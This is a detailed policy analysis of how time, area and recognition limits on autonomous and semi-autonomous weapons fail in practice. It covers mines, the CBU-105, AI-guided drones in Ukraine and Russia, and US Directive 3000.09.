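Aircraft or artillery usually scatter these mines over the surface of the ground. According to an Army field manual quoted by GAO, each mine receives two arming signals at launch, usually a physical one, such as spin, and an electronic one. A short countdown gives the mine time to come to rest. Its circuits then test themselves, and the roughly 0.5 per cent of mines that fail this test destroy themselves immediately. The rest stay active until something sets them off or they self-destruct, which happens after 80 to 100 per cent of the set time, so a 4-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

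If a mine fails to self-destruct, its backup is self-deactivation, in which a component that the fuze needs, normally the battery, runs down permanently. In American mines this should happen within 120 days.

If only the timer breaks, the mine remains dangerous until its battery runs out. If the battery fails early, the timer may never fire, but a fuze that runs on the same battery stops working too. But a deactivated mine still contains its explosive. GAO describes an antitank mine that did not explode when testers triggered it but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it.

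### What Amended Protocol II requires

The main treaty limits are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which diplomats call Amended Protocol II. It belongs to the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons. Its technical annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or missiles deliver:

- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
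- No more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days, counting both self-destruction and self-deactivation.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them arm, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. To get from 1,000 down to 10, the batteries must disable 99 of every 100 mines that the timers failed to destroy.

Multiplying the number of active mines by the days they stay active gives a rough measure of exposure. Over ten years, 10,000 mines without timers would add up to 36.5 million mine-days. Mines that only just met the treaty limits would add up to about 425,000, almost 99 per cent fewer, even if the last ten never stopped working. Most of the remaining exposure falls in the first month, when fighting may be keeping civilians away, so a mine-day then is probably less dangerous to them than one in the fifth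 year, after families have come home.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the soldiers fence, mark and watch the minefield and clear it before they leave. In effect, the treaty lets an army replace a limit on time with a limit on place. The limit on place is weaker in one respect, because an army that loses the ground to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear it, whereas a timer would keep running.

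The treaty gives no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible". The treaty does not cover anti-ship mines at sea.

### The 99.99 per cent claim

The Department of Defense told GAO that its self-destruct mechanisms worked 99.99 per cent of the time and the battery backup more than 99.999 per cent. It based both figures on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines behind. These results are good evidence for the first figure because they rule out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, a failure rate above about one in 22,000 under the test conditions. The sample is too small to establish the second figure, which would take about 300,000 mines without a failure.

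Other American documents are less encouraging. The field manual says that no mines should remain after the set time, but its next sentence says that 2 to 5 per cent fail to self-destruct as intended. An Army study from July 2000 found dud rates of more than 7 per cent for one artillery-fired antitank mine with a short timer and more than 10 per cent with a long one. In a test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a hazardous dud, meaning a mine that could still explode. At least 24 of the others had never armed. Dud rates therefore overstate the share of mines that remain active, sometimes greatly.

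The Gulf War provides the only large comparison between the mines' expected failure rate and their performance in the field. The services reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines. Nearly all were Gators, a mixture of antitank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop in cluster bombs. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have been left over. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977.

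The Department of Defense replied that the contractor's data were unreliable. In particular, the contractor had listed 746 duds of an artillery-fired antitank mine of which US forces had fired only 432. This is a good objection, and it probably applies to the other artillery mine too, since the contractor's 185 duds would be 43 per cent of all those fired. But even with both artillery mines left out, GAO's breakdown shows that the contractor counted 1,046 dud Gators, about 0.9 per cent of all the Gators dropped in the war and roughly 90 times the expected number. GAO also noted that the department had offered no alternative figures, and that its own programme manager had visited the clearance work and thought the recording thorough and accurate.

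| Basis | What it counts | Mines out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, 30 days | Most that may fail to self-destruct | 1,000 |
| Amended Protocol II, 120 days | Most that may still work as mines | 10 |
| Department of Defense claim | Failures to self-destruct | 1 |
| Army field manual | Failures to self-destruct as intended | 200 to 500 |
| Gators found in one Kuwaiti sector | Duds of any kind, as a share of all Gators used | 90 |

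The tests and the clearance figures could be reconciled if the 99.99 per cent figure describes only mines that armed. In Gator trials, 3 per cent of the antitank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At those rates, the war would have left about 4,000 Gators that were never active, far more than the contractor found. But the contractor's former staff, most of them retired military disposal experts, told GAO that the mines had failed to work as designed and could have been hazardous. Some thought they had seen Gators explode on their own more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. Officials also suggested that US forces might have dropped many more mines than they recorded, which would lower the failure rate. The evidence does not show how many of the 1,046 could still have killed somebody. Even if all of them could, the share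 would have been well within the treaty's 30-day limit, though about nine times its 120-day limit.

Conditions in the field probably account for some of the difference. According to Army manuals, sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces make these mines less reliable, and Marines in the Gulf found that blowing sand had buried mines that lay on the surface. The disposal teams' procedure for Gators was to wait 22 days, one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then normally to blow up any remaining mines from a distance.

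A working timer protects friendly troops only if they know where the mines are and when the timers will expire. According to an Army report that GAO cites, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units moved through Gator minefields they did not know existed. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, but the records for 142 of the 177 casualties from mines and unexploded munitions were too vague to rule out American mines as a cause. The Defense Department objected that there was no evidence they had caused any. Aircraft had scattered Gators around bridges and culverts where Scud launchers might hide, but no service reported that the mines had destroyed a launcher.

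### CAPTOR, a mine for deep water

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, relied on location and target type to limit the risk of striking the wrong target. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor. When its upward-looking sonar detected a hostile submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed in on the target. Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low, for reasons that do not depend on a timer. He writes that there were no civilian objects at that depth, that the mine ignored surface ships and responded only to a particular type of acoustic signature, and that friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them.

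Depth is the most dependable of these protections because it works even if the software is poor. At that depth, the density of false targets in the false-attack formula is close to zero, so neither the error rate nor the length of the watch matters much, whereas almost nowhere on land stays that empty for so long.

Surface ships passed overhead all the time, so recognition had to protect them, and Work gives no test results for it. Warning friendly submarines depended on accurate charts and good communication. The Gator missions went wrong on both, although a navy laying a few deep minefields in planned positions has an easier job than an air force dropping mines in the middle of a ground offensive. The safeguards were weakest for neutral submarines. The Soviet Union exported submarines, so a neutral navy might have operated one with a matching signature, and the United States would have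 had good reason not to tell that navy where the mines were.

### The CBU-105 and its forty warheads

The CBU-105 is a cluster bomb with 40 warheads that search for vehicles by themselves, but only within a very small area and for a very short time. The bomb opens above the target and releases ten canisters on parachutes. Each canister fires a small rocket motor, spins and throws out four warheads about the size of an ice hockey puck, which the manufacturer, Textron, calls skeets. If a skeet's infrared sensor detects the heat of a vehicle as it flies over the ground, the warhead explodes and drives a slug of metal down through the roof. The CBU-105 is the CBU-97 with a tail kit that steers it to correct for wind. Because a person selects the group of vehicles before release, Work classes it as semi-autonomous.

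Work gives two inconsistent figures for the area one bomb can cover. He writes that it can at best attack targets in an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, but that releasing the skeets higher up lets it cover a group spread over 15 acres. The first area is about 17 acres, so the supposedly larger one is smaller. A better source is Colonel William Wise, who directed the Air Force programme. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998), he gave about 500 by 1,200 feet for the original weapon. The magazine reported that an improved version, which would release its skeets from a greater height, would cover about 600 by 1,800 feet. That is 1.8 times the original area, which agrees with Textron's claim, reported by Flight International, that a test of the improved weapon nearly doubled the area.

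| Source | Area as published | Acres | Square kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, original version | 500 by 1,200 feet | 14 | 0.056 |
| Work, higher release | 15 acres | 15 | 0.061 |
| Work, best case | 1,500 by 500 feet | 17 | 0.070 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, improved version | 600 by 1,800 feet | 25 | 0.100 |

LOCAAS, the search munition the Pentagon did not field, was meant to search 50 square kilometres, about 500 times as much as the improved CBU-105. The CBU-105 also searches for much less time. In a drop from high altitude, its canisters hang on their parachutes for about 20 seconds, and according to DefenseMirror's *TDS Receives 257M contract for SFW from US Air Force*, a skeet that finds no target should destroy itself within eight seconds of launch. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 300 metres in those 28 seconds. That is enough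 to bring it into the target area, but traffic has much less time to change than during a half-hour flight.

Such a small area can make up for poor recognition. If the 25 false targets in the Air Force researchers' example were spread evenly over 50 square kilometres, the improved CBU-105's footprint would contain an average of 0.05 false targets. Even if the skeets attacked every vehicle they detected, the chance of a false attack would be about 5 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a munition that had much better recognition but passed all 25 false targets.

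That figure assumes a random patch of ground, but commanders aim this weapon at groups of vehicles. If civilians are fleeing along the same road as a retreating army, the density of civilian vehicles inside the footprint could be hundreds of times the regional average, and any of the 40 warheads could hit one. The risk then also depends on how well the weapon can distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, writes that older weapons of this general kind, some still in service, have only a limited ability to do so. The improved skeet detects an object's heat and also uses a laser to measure its height, which should help. But the Air Force also wanted it to find cooler targets and damage unarmoured vehicles, and both changes widen the range of things it can attack.

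The United States first used the CBU-105 in combat in Iraq in 2003. Jenzen-Jones describes an attack that April, during the advance on Kirkuk, in which an American air controller called for 16 of the bombs against armoured vehicles, guns, lorries and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. They carried 640 skeets in total, and the controller said they destroyed more in five minutes than 16 ordinary bombs could have. The account comes from a Textron publication and has no count of wrong hits or unexploded skeets. An enemy-held ridge also suits such a weapon because most of the vehicles there are likely to be military. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*, American forces have used the CBU-105 in combat only once since 2003.

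### Brimstone and its laser

Britain's Brimstone is a larger, air-launched anti-armour missile. The original version, which entered service with the Royal Air Force in 2005, finds vehicles with a millimetre-wave radar and needs no help after launch. The aircraft's crew can set the area where the missile searches for targets, and it is designed to destroy itself if it finds none there. Within that area, the seeker chooses which vehicle to attack.

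A few years later Britain added a version with a second form of guidance. A person points a laser at the chosen vehicle, and the missile follows the reflection. The usual explanation is that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to identify each target. This is plausible because insurgents there drove the same pickups and motorcycles as everybody else, so recognising the vehicle was not enough. But governments seldom publish such rules, and a laser also helps to hit small or fast-moving targets, so the rules may not have been the only reason.

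### How often the CBU-105's limits fail

In June 2008 the US defence secretary required cluster munitions to leave less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Textron said its Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the only air-dropped weapon that met the standard. DefenseMirror reports the company's claim that a skeet that finds no target destroys itself either eight seconds after launch or within 50 feet of the ground, and that these two mechanisms together are more than 99 per cent reliable. Textron also added a third mechanism because of concern about unexploded munitions, according to Aviation Week's *Textron adds triple-redundant self-destruct systems to Sensor Fuzed Weapon*.

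UPI (2009) reported three successful flight tests in Florida, but these are too few to prove the claim. If each test used one bomb and all 120 skeets worked, the tests would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 skeets, or eight bombs, without a failure. The Air Force had run more than 111 tests of the weapon by early 1998, so it probably has the data to calculate a rate. The Pentagon's test office gave no failure rate in its 1998 report or in its later *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, which found that the improved version met all its requirements.

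DOT&E's 1998 report, *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, describes a failure of the limit on area. In several tests the bomb opened too early, at high altitude, probably because of its proximity fuze. Canisters released too high drift further on their parachutes, so the skeets may search the wrong ground even if every timer works correctly. The early openings fell within the fuze's stated reliability, so a fuze could meet its specification and still sometimes open a bomb in the wrong place.

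The weapon's record in Yemen is worse. After a Saudi-led coalition began bombing there in March 2015, Human Rights Watch reported that CBU-105 attacks had wounded at least two civilians. The online munitions archive OSMP quotes that finding beside a photograph, dated 27 April 2015, of two of the canisters on the ground. One had released all four of its skeets, but the other still had two attached. The eight-second countdown begins at launch, so a skeet that never leaves its canister probably never starts it. If both canisters came from one bomb and its other 38 skeets worked, the two left behind would still be 5 per cent of the total. One photograph cannot establish a failure rate, because people photograph the canisters that failed. It does show how a fault earlier in the sequence can stop several safety mechanisms from working at once, and a reliability figure for skeets in flight would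 not count such a fault. Textron has since stopped making the weapon, whose sales had depended on foreign customers, according to Aviation Week's *Textron Kills War-driven Sensor-Fuzed Weapon In Restructuring*.

The mine timer is the only one of these limits with a published test record large enough to support a failure rate, and that record comes from a proving ground. The 99 per cent figure for the skeet comes from its manufacturer. The CBU-105's footprint, CAPTOR's acoustic filter and Brimstone's search boundary are design values, and a commander who relies on them also needs to know how often the weapon attacks something outside them.

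## Loitering munitions and AI-guided drones

Loitering munitions are expendable flying weapons that can wait or search over an area before they attack. Israel's Harpy, one of the earliest, can search a wide area for hours and attacks when it detects a radar. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) write in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that Harpy can find radars whose locations were unknown before launch. By comparison, a CBU-105 warhead searches a small patch of ground for a few seconds, and HARM, the radar-homing missile that damaged a Patriot radar in 2003, flies for only a few minutes.

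### What a radar signal establishes

A radar signal is a good clue to the type of target. Tractors and lorries do not transmit one, and an air defence radar usually has a different frequency and pulse pattern from an airport's or a merchant ship's. Harpy should therefore encounter few objects that it could mistake for its target, even over a large inhabited area.

The radar signal gives no information about the people nearby. Harpy has no camera, as Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, so it cannot show an operator whether the radar is beside a block of flats. The signal also does not establish whose radar it is, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed air defence systems. During a flight of several hours, friendly troops might also capture a radar that was hostile at launch.

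The only change Harpy can respond to after launch is the loss of the radar signal, which makes it break off the attack and go back to loitering. It therefore spares a crew that switches off its radar to save itself, even if the crew intends to keep fighting, but it can still strike a crew that has surrendered and left its radar on.

Bode and Watts write that it is unclear whether any armed force has used Harpy in its autonomous mode. Russia may now be adding a similar capability to a much more common weapon. According to *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, Ukraine's military intelligence says Russia has begun fitting radar-homing seekers to the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136 drone. The drone had previously flown mostly to coordinates its operators entered beforehand.

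### The catalogue of 24 loitering munitions

Later designs search for a much wider range of targets. Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from ten countries, using makers' brochures, government statements, press reports and social media. They chose weapons to cover established producers (eight are Israeli and four American), newer producers such as Turkey, China and Poland, and weapons with a combat record. They included a few that never entered service but left out the Shahed-136, partly because they were unsure it counted as a loitering munition. Because of this selection method, the proportions in the catalogue are not estimates for all loitering munitions.

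In a later article, Bode and Watts report that 14 of the 24 weapons in their catalogue have anti-personnel target profiles and that makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Their original report lists 14 that can carry a fragmentation warhead for attacking people, including three that they class mainly as anti-armour weapons. This count includes weapons that can attack people whether or not they can find them without help. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the catalogue to claim that at least 14 models appear able to target individual people autonomously. That seems to go too far, because Bode and Watts found only eight whose makers or other sources describe any target recognition software, although all 24 could navigate at least partly on their own.

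The anti-personnel weapons can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A weapon with a 50-kilometre range can reach about 7,900 square kilometres, more than 150 times the area LOCAAS was meant to search. No munition could search all of that area in one flight, but people anywhere inside it could be at risk unless somebody sets a smaller boundary.

Most makers of loitering munitions say that an operator must approve each attack, and most of the weapons have an abort command. Some may have autonomous functions, but Bode and Watts could not establish whether armed forces use them. Rules of engagement are seldom public, and makers may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to regulators.

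Turkey's Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter that can fly for 30 minutes, shows how little outsiders can verify. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel made the claim in one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages, and did not say whether the Kargu-2 was in its autonomous mode or whether it hurt anybody. Its maker, STM, had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", but said after the report that an operator fully controlled every strike. Bode and Watts think the company probably changed its description rather than the weapon.

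### Completing an attack on a target a person chose

In Ukraine and Russia, the better-documented use of machine vision is to complete an attack that a person has started. The operator flies the drone by video, chooses a target and marks it on the screen. Software then keeps the object in the camera's view and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Soldiers call this target lock or last-mile guidance. It is semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

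VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (2026) describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka. Russian jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones that Ukrainian crews sent against a warehouse. A third crew used a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with target lock. They checked the camera image against a digital map, locked onto the building's east side and handed control to the software. The drone lost its link near the ground, but another drone filmed it hitting the outer wall. Bumblebee's maker claims in its documents that the drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but gives no count of wrong hits there.

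The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to the study, last-mile guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment, not results from a controlled test. They measure hits on chosen targets and do not distinguish between a miss that lands in an empty field and one that strikes a house.

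Fewer misses should still make bystanders safer, because a drone that misses may explode somewhere its crew did not intend. Crews lose nearly six drones for every hit at a hit rate of 15 per cent, but only one for every three hits at 75 per cent.

The short flight after the drone locks onto a target also limits the risk. The Decoder reports that Ukrainian recognition software now works at an average range of one kilometre in combat. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 36 seconds. The area in which it can cause unintended harm is therefore small, but a person can walk 50 metres in that time and enter the blast area after the operator's last look.

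The software can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The mistake was harmless, but the software could have switched to a civilian car in the same way. Ukraine's military intelligence says that operators guide the Lancet in real time and that Russia is trying to make it more autonomous, according to Kyiv Post.

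### Searching without an operator

The best evidence that drones now search for their own targets comes from wreckage examined by Ukrainian specialists. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency (GUR) published a breakdown of the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, and said it could search for and select targets by itself. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* lists the main parts, including a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, which is powerful enough to run image recognition on board. These parts are consistent with the claim but don't prove it, because the same computer can compare the ground below with stored photographs for navigation, and the drone also carried a mobile phone modem through which an operator could have controlled it.

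In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, reported that he had found a third wrecked V2U without a modem, according to Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026). He wrote that the drone no longer had any communications link. Without one, nobody could have approved its final choice of target. The missing modem does not show how the drone finds a target, however, because a cruise missile with fixed coordinates does not need an operator either.

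CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. It infers autonomy from the drones' missing parts and their behaviour in combat, including apparently independent target selection. This is an outside assessment, but it relies on Ukrainian examinations. Beskrestnov also wrote that V2Us had attacked crowds at a market. He gave no evidence showing whether the software mistook the people for something else, whether somebody had made them a target, or whether a person was in control.

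The V2U's reported performance would allow a long search. *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* gives a speed of 60 to 100 kilometres an hour and a flight time of up to two hours, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* gives a reach of 60 kilometres behind the front. After flying that far, the drone would have 60 to 84 minutes left, enough to fly another 60 to 140 kilometres. Assuming its camera covers a strip one kilometre wide, it could search 60 to 140 square kilometres. The upper figure may be too high, because few aircraft can fly for their maximum time at top speed. Even the lower figure is more than the 50 square kilometres planned for LOCAAS.

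The strongest evidence about target selection comes from Russian tests in the Zaporizhzhia region between May and July 2026, which *The New York Times* investigated. The Molniya drones in these tests carried the same Nvidia module. According to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, Ukrainian specialists recovered a unit with unencrypted memory, which let them examine its software and stored images. They concluded that operators set only the general area or objective and that the drone selected the exact object to hit. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* adds that the reporters saw two of the damaged guidance systems, and that the software appeared to have learned to recognise several types of target, including petrol stations.

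Software and images from a drone's memory are much better evidence than a list of its parts. But the analysis comes from Ukraine, which is fighting in the war and has a reason to stress what the components can do because it wants tighter sanctions on them. Publishing the software, or letting foreign laboratories examine it, would make the finding easier to check.

Ukrainian air defence officials said that one of these drones killed three people in an attack on a petrol station on 6 July. Experts told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous target selection killing civilians. The strike may have been intended. If the developers trained the software to find petrol stations, and operators sent the drone to an area that contained one, the drone probably hit what they intended. Restricting a drone to a list of target types does not protect civilians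 at sites of a type on the list.

The evidence for independent search on the Ukrainian side is weaker. УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* (2026) cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, who says that all systems now on the battlefield keep a person largely in control. An attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 came close to independent search. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and followed a planned route with the help of AI, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. The location reduced the risk of striking the wrong target, because a bomber base contains little that a drone could mistake for a bomber except other military aircraft.

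This restraint may not last. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

### Why learned recognition fails in new conditions

LOCAAS compared three-dimensional shapes with a stored library. Newer drones mostly use cameras and software that learns from examples. Developers train the software on many labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. The developers don't specify which features it should use. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand on bare earth and most of the tractors on grass, the software may learn to rely partly on the ground. It would then do well on similar pictures but be more likely to mistake a tractor in a ploughed field for a tank.

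Several ordinary changes can cause such errors:

- **Season.** Snow hides tracks and wheels, summer leaves break up outlines, and low winter sun casts long shadows.
- **Angle.** A vehicle looks different from directly above than from the side, and a diving drone sees angles that a level one does not.
- **Damage.** A burnt-out tank may still look like a working one, while a working tank under improvised armour may look like a shed.
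- **Decoys.** An enemy who knows roughly what the software looks for can build it out of wood and canvas.

Training on more varied images reduces these errors, but developers can only include conditions they have thought of and can photograph. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile says its software learned from more than 800,000 images. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that these would make less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon. Running time is a poor measure of variety, because 800,000 carefully chosen photographs could show far more conditions than ten hours of film. The number of images is not much better, since it does not indicate how many include snow, wreckage or civilian vehicles.

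The Decoder reports that Ukrainian recognition software works at up to two kilometres in ideal conditions but averages half that in combat. The CSIS study also describes software designed to spot decoys that fool people, but gives no error rate for it. It does give a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent for a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones by their sound, but that network only sends warnings. For a weapon, the most useful figure would be how often the software mistakes harmless objects for targets in each season, from each angle and among decoys, which a hit rate does not measure.

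A drone on a longer mission encounters more of these conditions. One that flies for 36 seconds towards a marked vehicle sees one place in one kind of light, but in two hours it may cross woods, villages and burnt fields while the sun sets. In the table, which uses invented rates to show the effect, the software mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a target in conditions like those in its training pictures, and one in 20 in unfamiliar conditions.

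| Mission | Harmless objects in familiar conditions | Harmless objects in unfamiliar conditions | Expected wrong declarations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Long, all familiar | 500 | 0 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Long, one-tenth unfamiliar | 450 | 50 | 2.95 | 95% |

In the last row, the 50 unfamiliar objects cause about 85 per cent of the expected errors. A tester who used only familiar pictures would predict the number of errors in the middle row. The false-attack formula treats the error rate *q* and the area *A* as independent, but with learned recognition a larger area can also raise *q*.

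Some mistakes would remain even if the software recognised every object correctly. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that tanks and howitzers look unlike almost anything else a drone will meet, but both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport. A van carrying ammunition may look the same as one carrying bread. Beskrestnov suggests that a V2U could patrol a road or railway for targets, where it would meet most civilian traffic.

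### How jamming weakens human confirmation

Every day in Ukraine, both armies jam the kind of data link the Air Force wanted for LOCAAS. When the link is jammed, a drone that needs approval does not attack. This protects bystanders, but the crew loses the drone and the target remains. Drones without last-mile guidance, which crews must steer all the way to the target, have low hit rates.

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a drone will do when its link fails. It can abandon the attack, continue towards a target a person has marked, or start looking for a target itself. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) quotes an expert describing the last option, in which an operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone then searches alone. Continuing towards a marked target preserves the human decision but removes the chance to abort, while searching alone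 leaves the choice of target to the software.

The difference may be a software setting, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. According to Wood and colleagues, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones promises "precise targeting even if communication is lost", a phrase that could describe either arrangement. Wahid Nawabi, who heads the American maker of the Switchblade munitions, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". These manufacturers' claims don't establish how soldiers use the weapons.

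Jamming can also defeat a limit on area, because a drone can stay inside a boundary only if it can determine its position. The V2U has a single satellite navigation receiver, and Ukraine's military intelligence thinks it navigates mainly by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground. Fresh snow or shelling could spoil that comparison. UNN's expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Over that distance, an uncorrected drift of 1 per cent would put the drone two kilometres off course. A timer is more dependable under jamming, because an onboard clock works without any signal.

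Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers were also working on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot break that link, so the operator can watch and steer until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or snap, so these drones suit short attacks near the front better than search missions far behind it, where independent search is riskiest.

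### Could better recognition justify wider searches?

A supporter of autonomous search can argue that limits on area make up for poor recognition, and should loosen as recognition improves. A tenfold cut in the error rate would offset a tenfold increase in area. Where the alternative is artillery fire across the same district, or a tired operator guessing from a broken video picture, insisting on a small search area could leave civilians in more danger if the software proved more accurate than either.

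The argument applies only to mistakes that better recognition can prevent. Suppose that out of every 1,000 harmless vehicles, a drone attacks one because the software misreads it and another because it is identical to vehicles the enemy uses. Cutting misreadings by 90 per cent would lower the total from 2 to 1.1. The permitted area could then grow by about 80 per cent rather than tenfold, and even perfect recognition would only allow it to double.

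The improvement must also hold in the added search area. A drone that makes few mistakes over one stretch of front in summer may make many more 60 kilometres away in winter, where there could be different vehicles and more civilians. Before widening the search, a commander would need error rates from similar areas and conditions, measured on objects the developers had not used for training.

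## United States policy on autonomy in weapons

The main US rules for weapons that search for their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that also defines an unintended engagement. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can replace it without a vote in Congress. Deputy defence secretaries signed both editions, Ashton Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

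The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with what its commander and operators intended. If it could not, it had to stop or get input from a human operator before continuing. The 2023 edition kept this rule and added that engagements must also stay within a geographic area consistent with those intentions.

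| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot finish within them | Stop, or get operator input before continuing | The same |
| Who approves development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman |
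| Who approves fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from this approval | Those protecting bases, vehicles and ships with people in them | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Covers everything except the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

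Suppose a commander allows a munition to search a box of 50 square kilometres for 15 minutes. When the time runs out, the munition must stop or request operator input. If it has no working data link, it must stop. The 2023 text applies the same requirement if the lorry it is attacking drives out of the box, whereas the 2012 timing rule would have let the munition follow.

In the official announcement *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core of the directive as unchanged. That is fair for most weapons, but the limit on area was a real addition for weapons that search for targets.

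Neither edition contains a maximum area, duration or error rate. The commander and operators set the limits, so a weapon meant to search 500 square kilometres for six hours can comply if it stays within those bounds. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, because a cap suited to the open ocean would be far too loose over a city. But figures for each weapon would let outsiders see how much risk the Pentagon had accepted. The 2023 edition requires the under secretary for research to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so such figures may exist in other documents.

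Limits on time and area also do not prevent a weapon from striking the wrong target within them. In the Air Force models, the best strategy for a munition about to run out of fuel was to attack everything it met, which it could do within both limits. Another addition in 2023 addresses this risk more directly by requiring reviewers to verify, before development begins, that the weapon's design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets".

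### Which weapons get a senior review

The officials in the table review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep to its limits, that the tests are realistic and that lawyers have examined the weapon. In the second review, they must also verify that someone will monitor whether changes in where or how the weapon is used could cause it to fail.

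Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. Patriot qualifies for the exemption when it defends a base, even though it killed three allied aircrew in 2003. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a crew inside. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and comply with the rule on time and area. LOCAAS, the search munition the Pentagon did not field, would have needed the senior review because it was meant to hunt for targets rather than for defense.

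Under the 2012 edition, an armed drone with semi-autonomous weapons that lost its link, for example through jamming, was not to choose targets that no operator had selected. Hicks's edition omits that sentence, but it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior approval only if the weapon has no autonomous mode. A drone designed to search for targets on its own when jammed would therefore still need approval.

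The directive requires a new review of a weapon that has already passed if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. It does not list changes to search area or duration. Tripling the area might count as a new mission, but reviewers could remove the doubt by writing the tested limits into their approval. Commanders are told to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval, but this restricts the search only if the test or approval documents specify an area and a duration.

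The department can also waive the senior review. Under the 2012 policy, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The newer text omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon.

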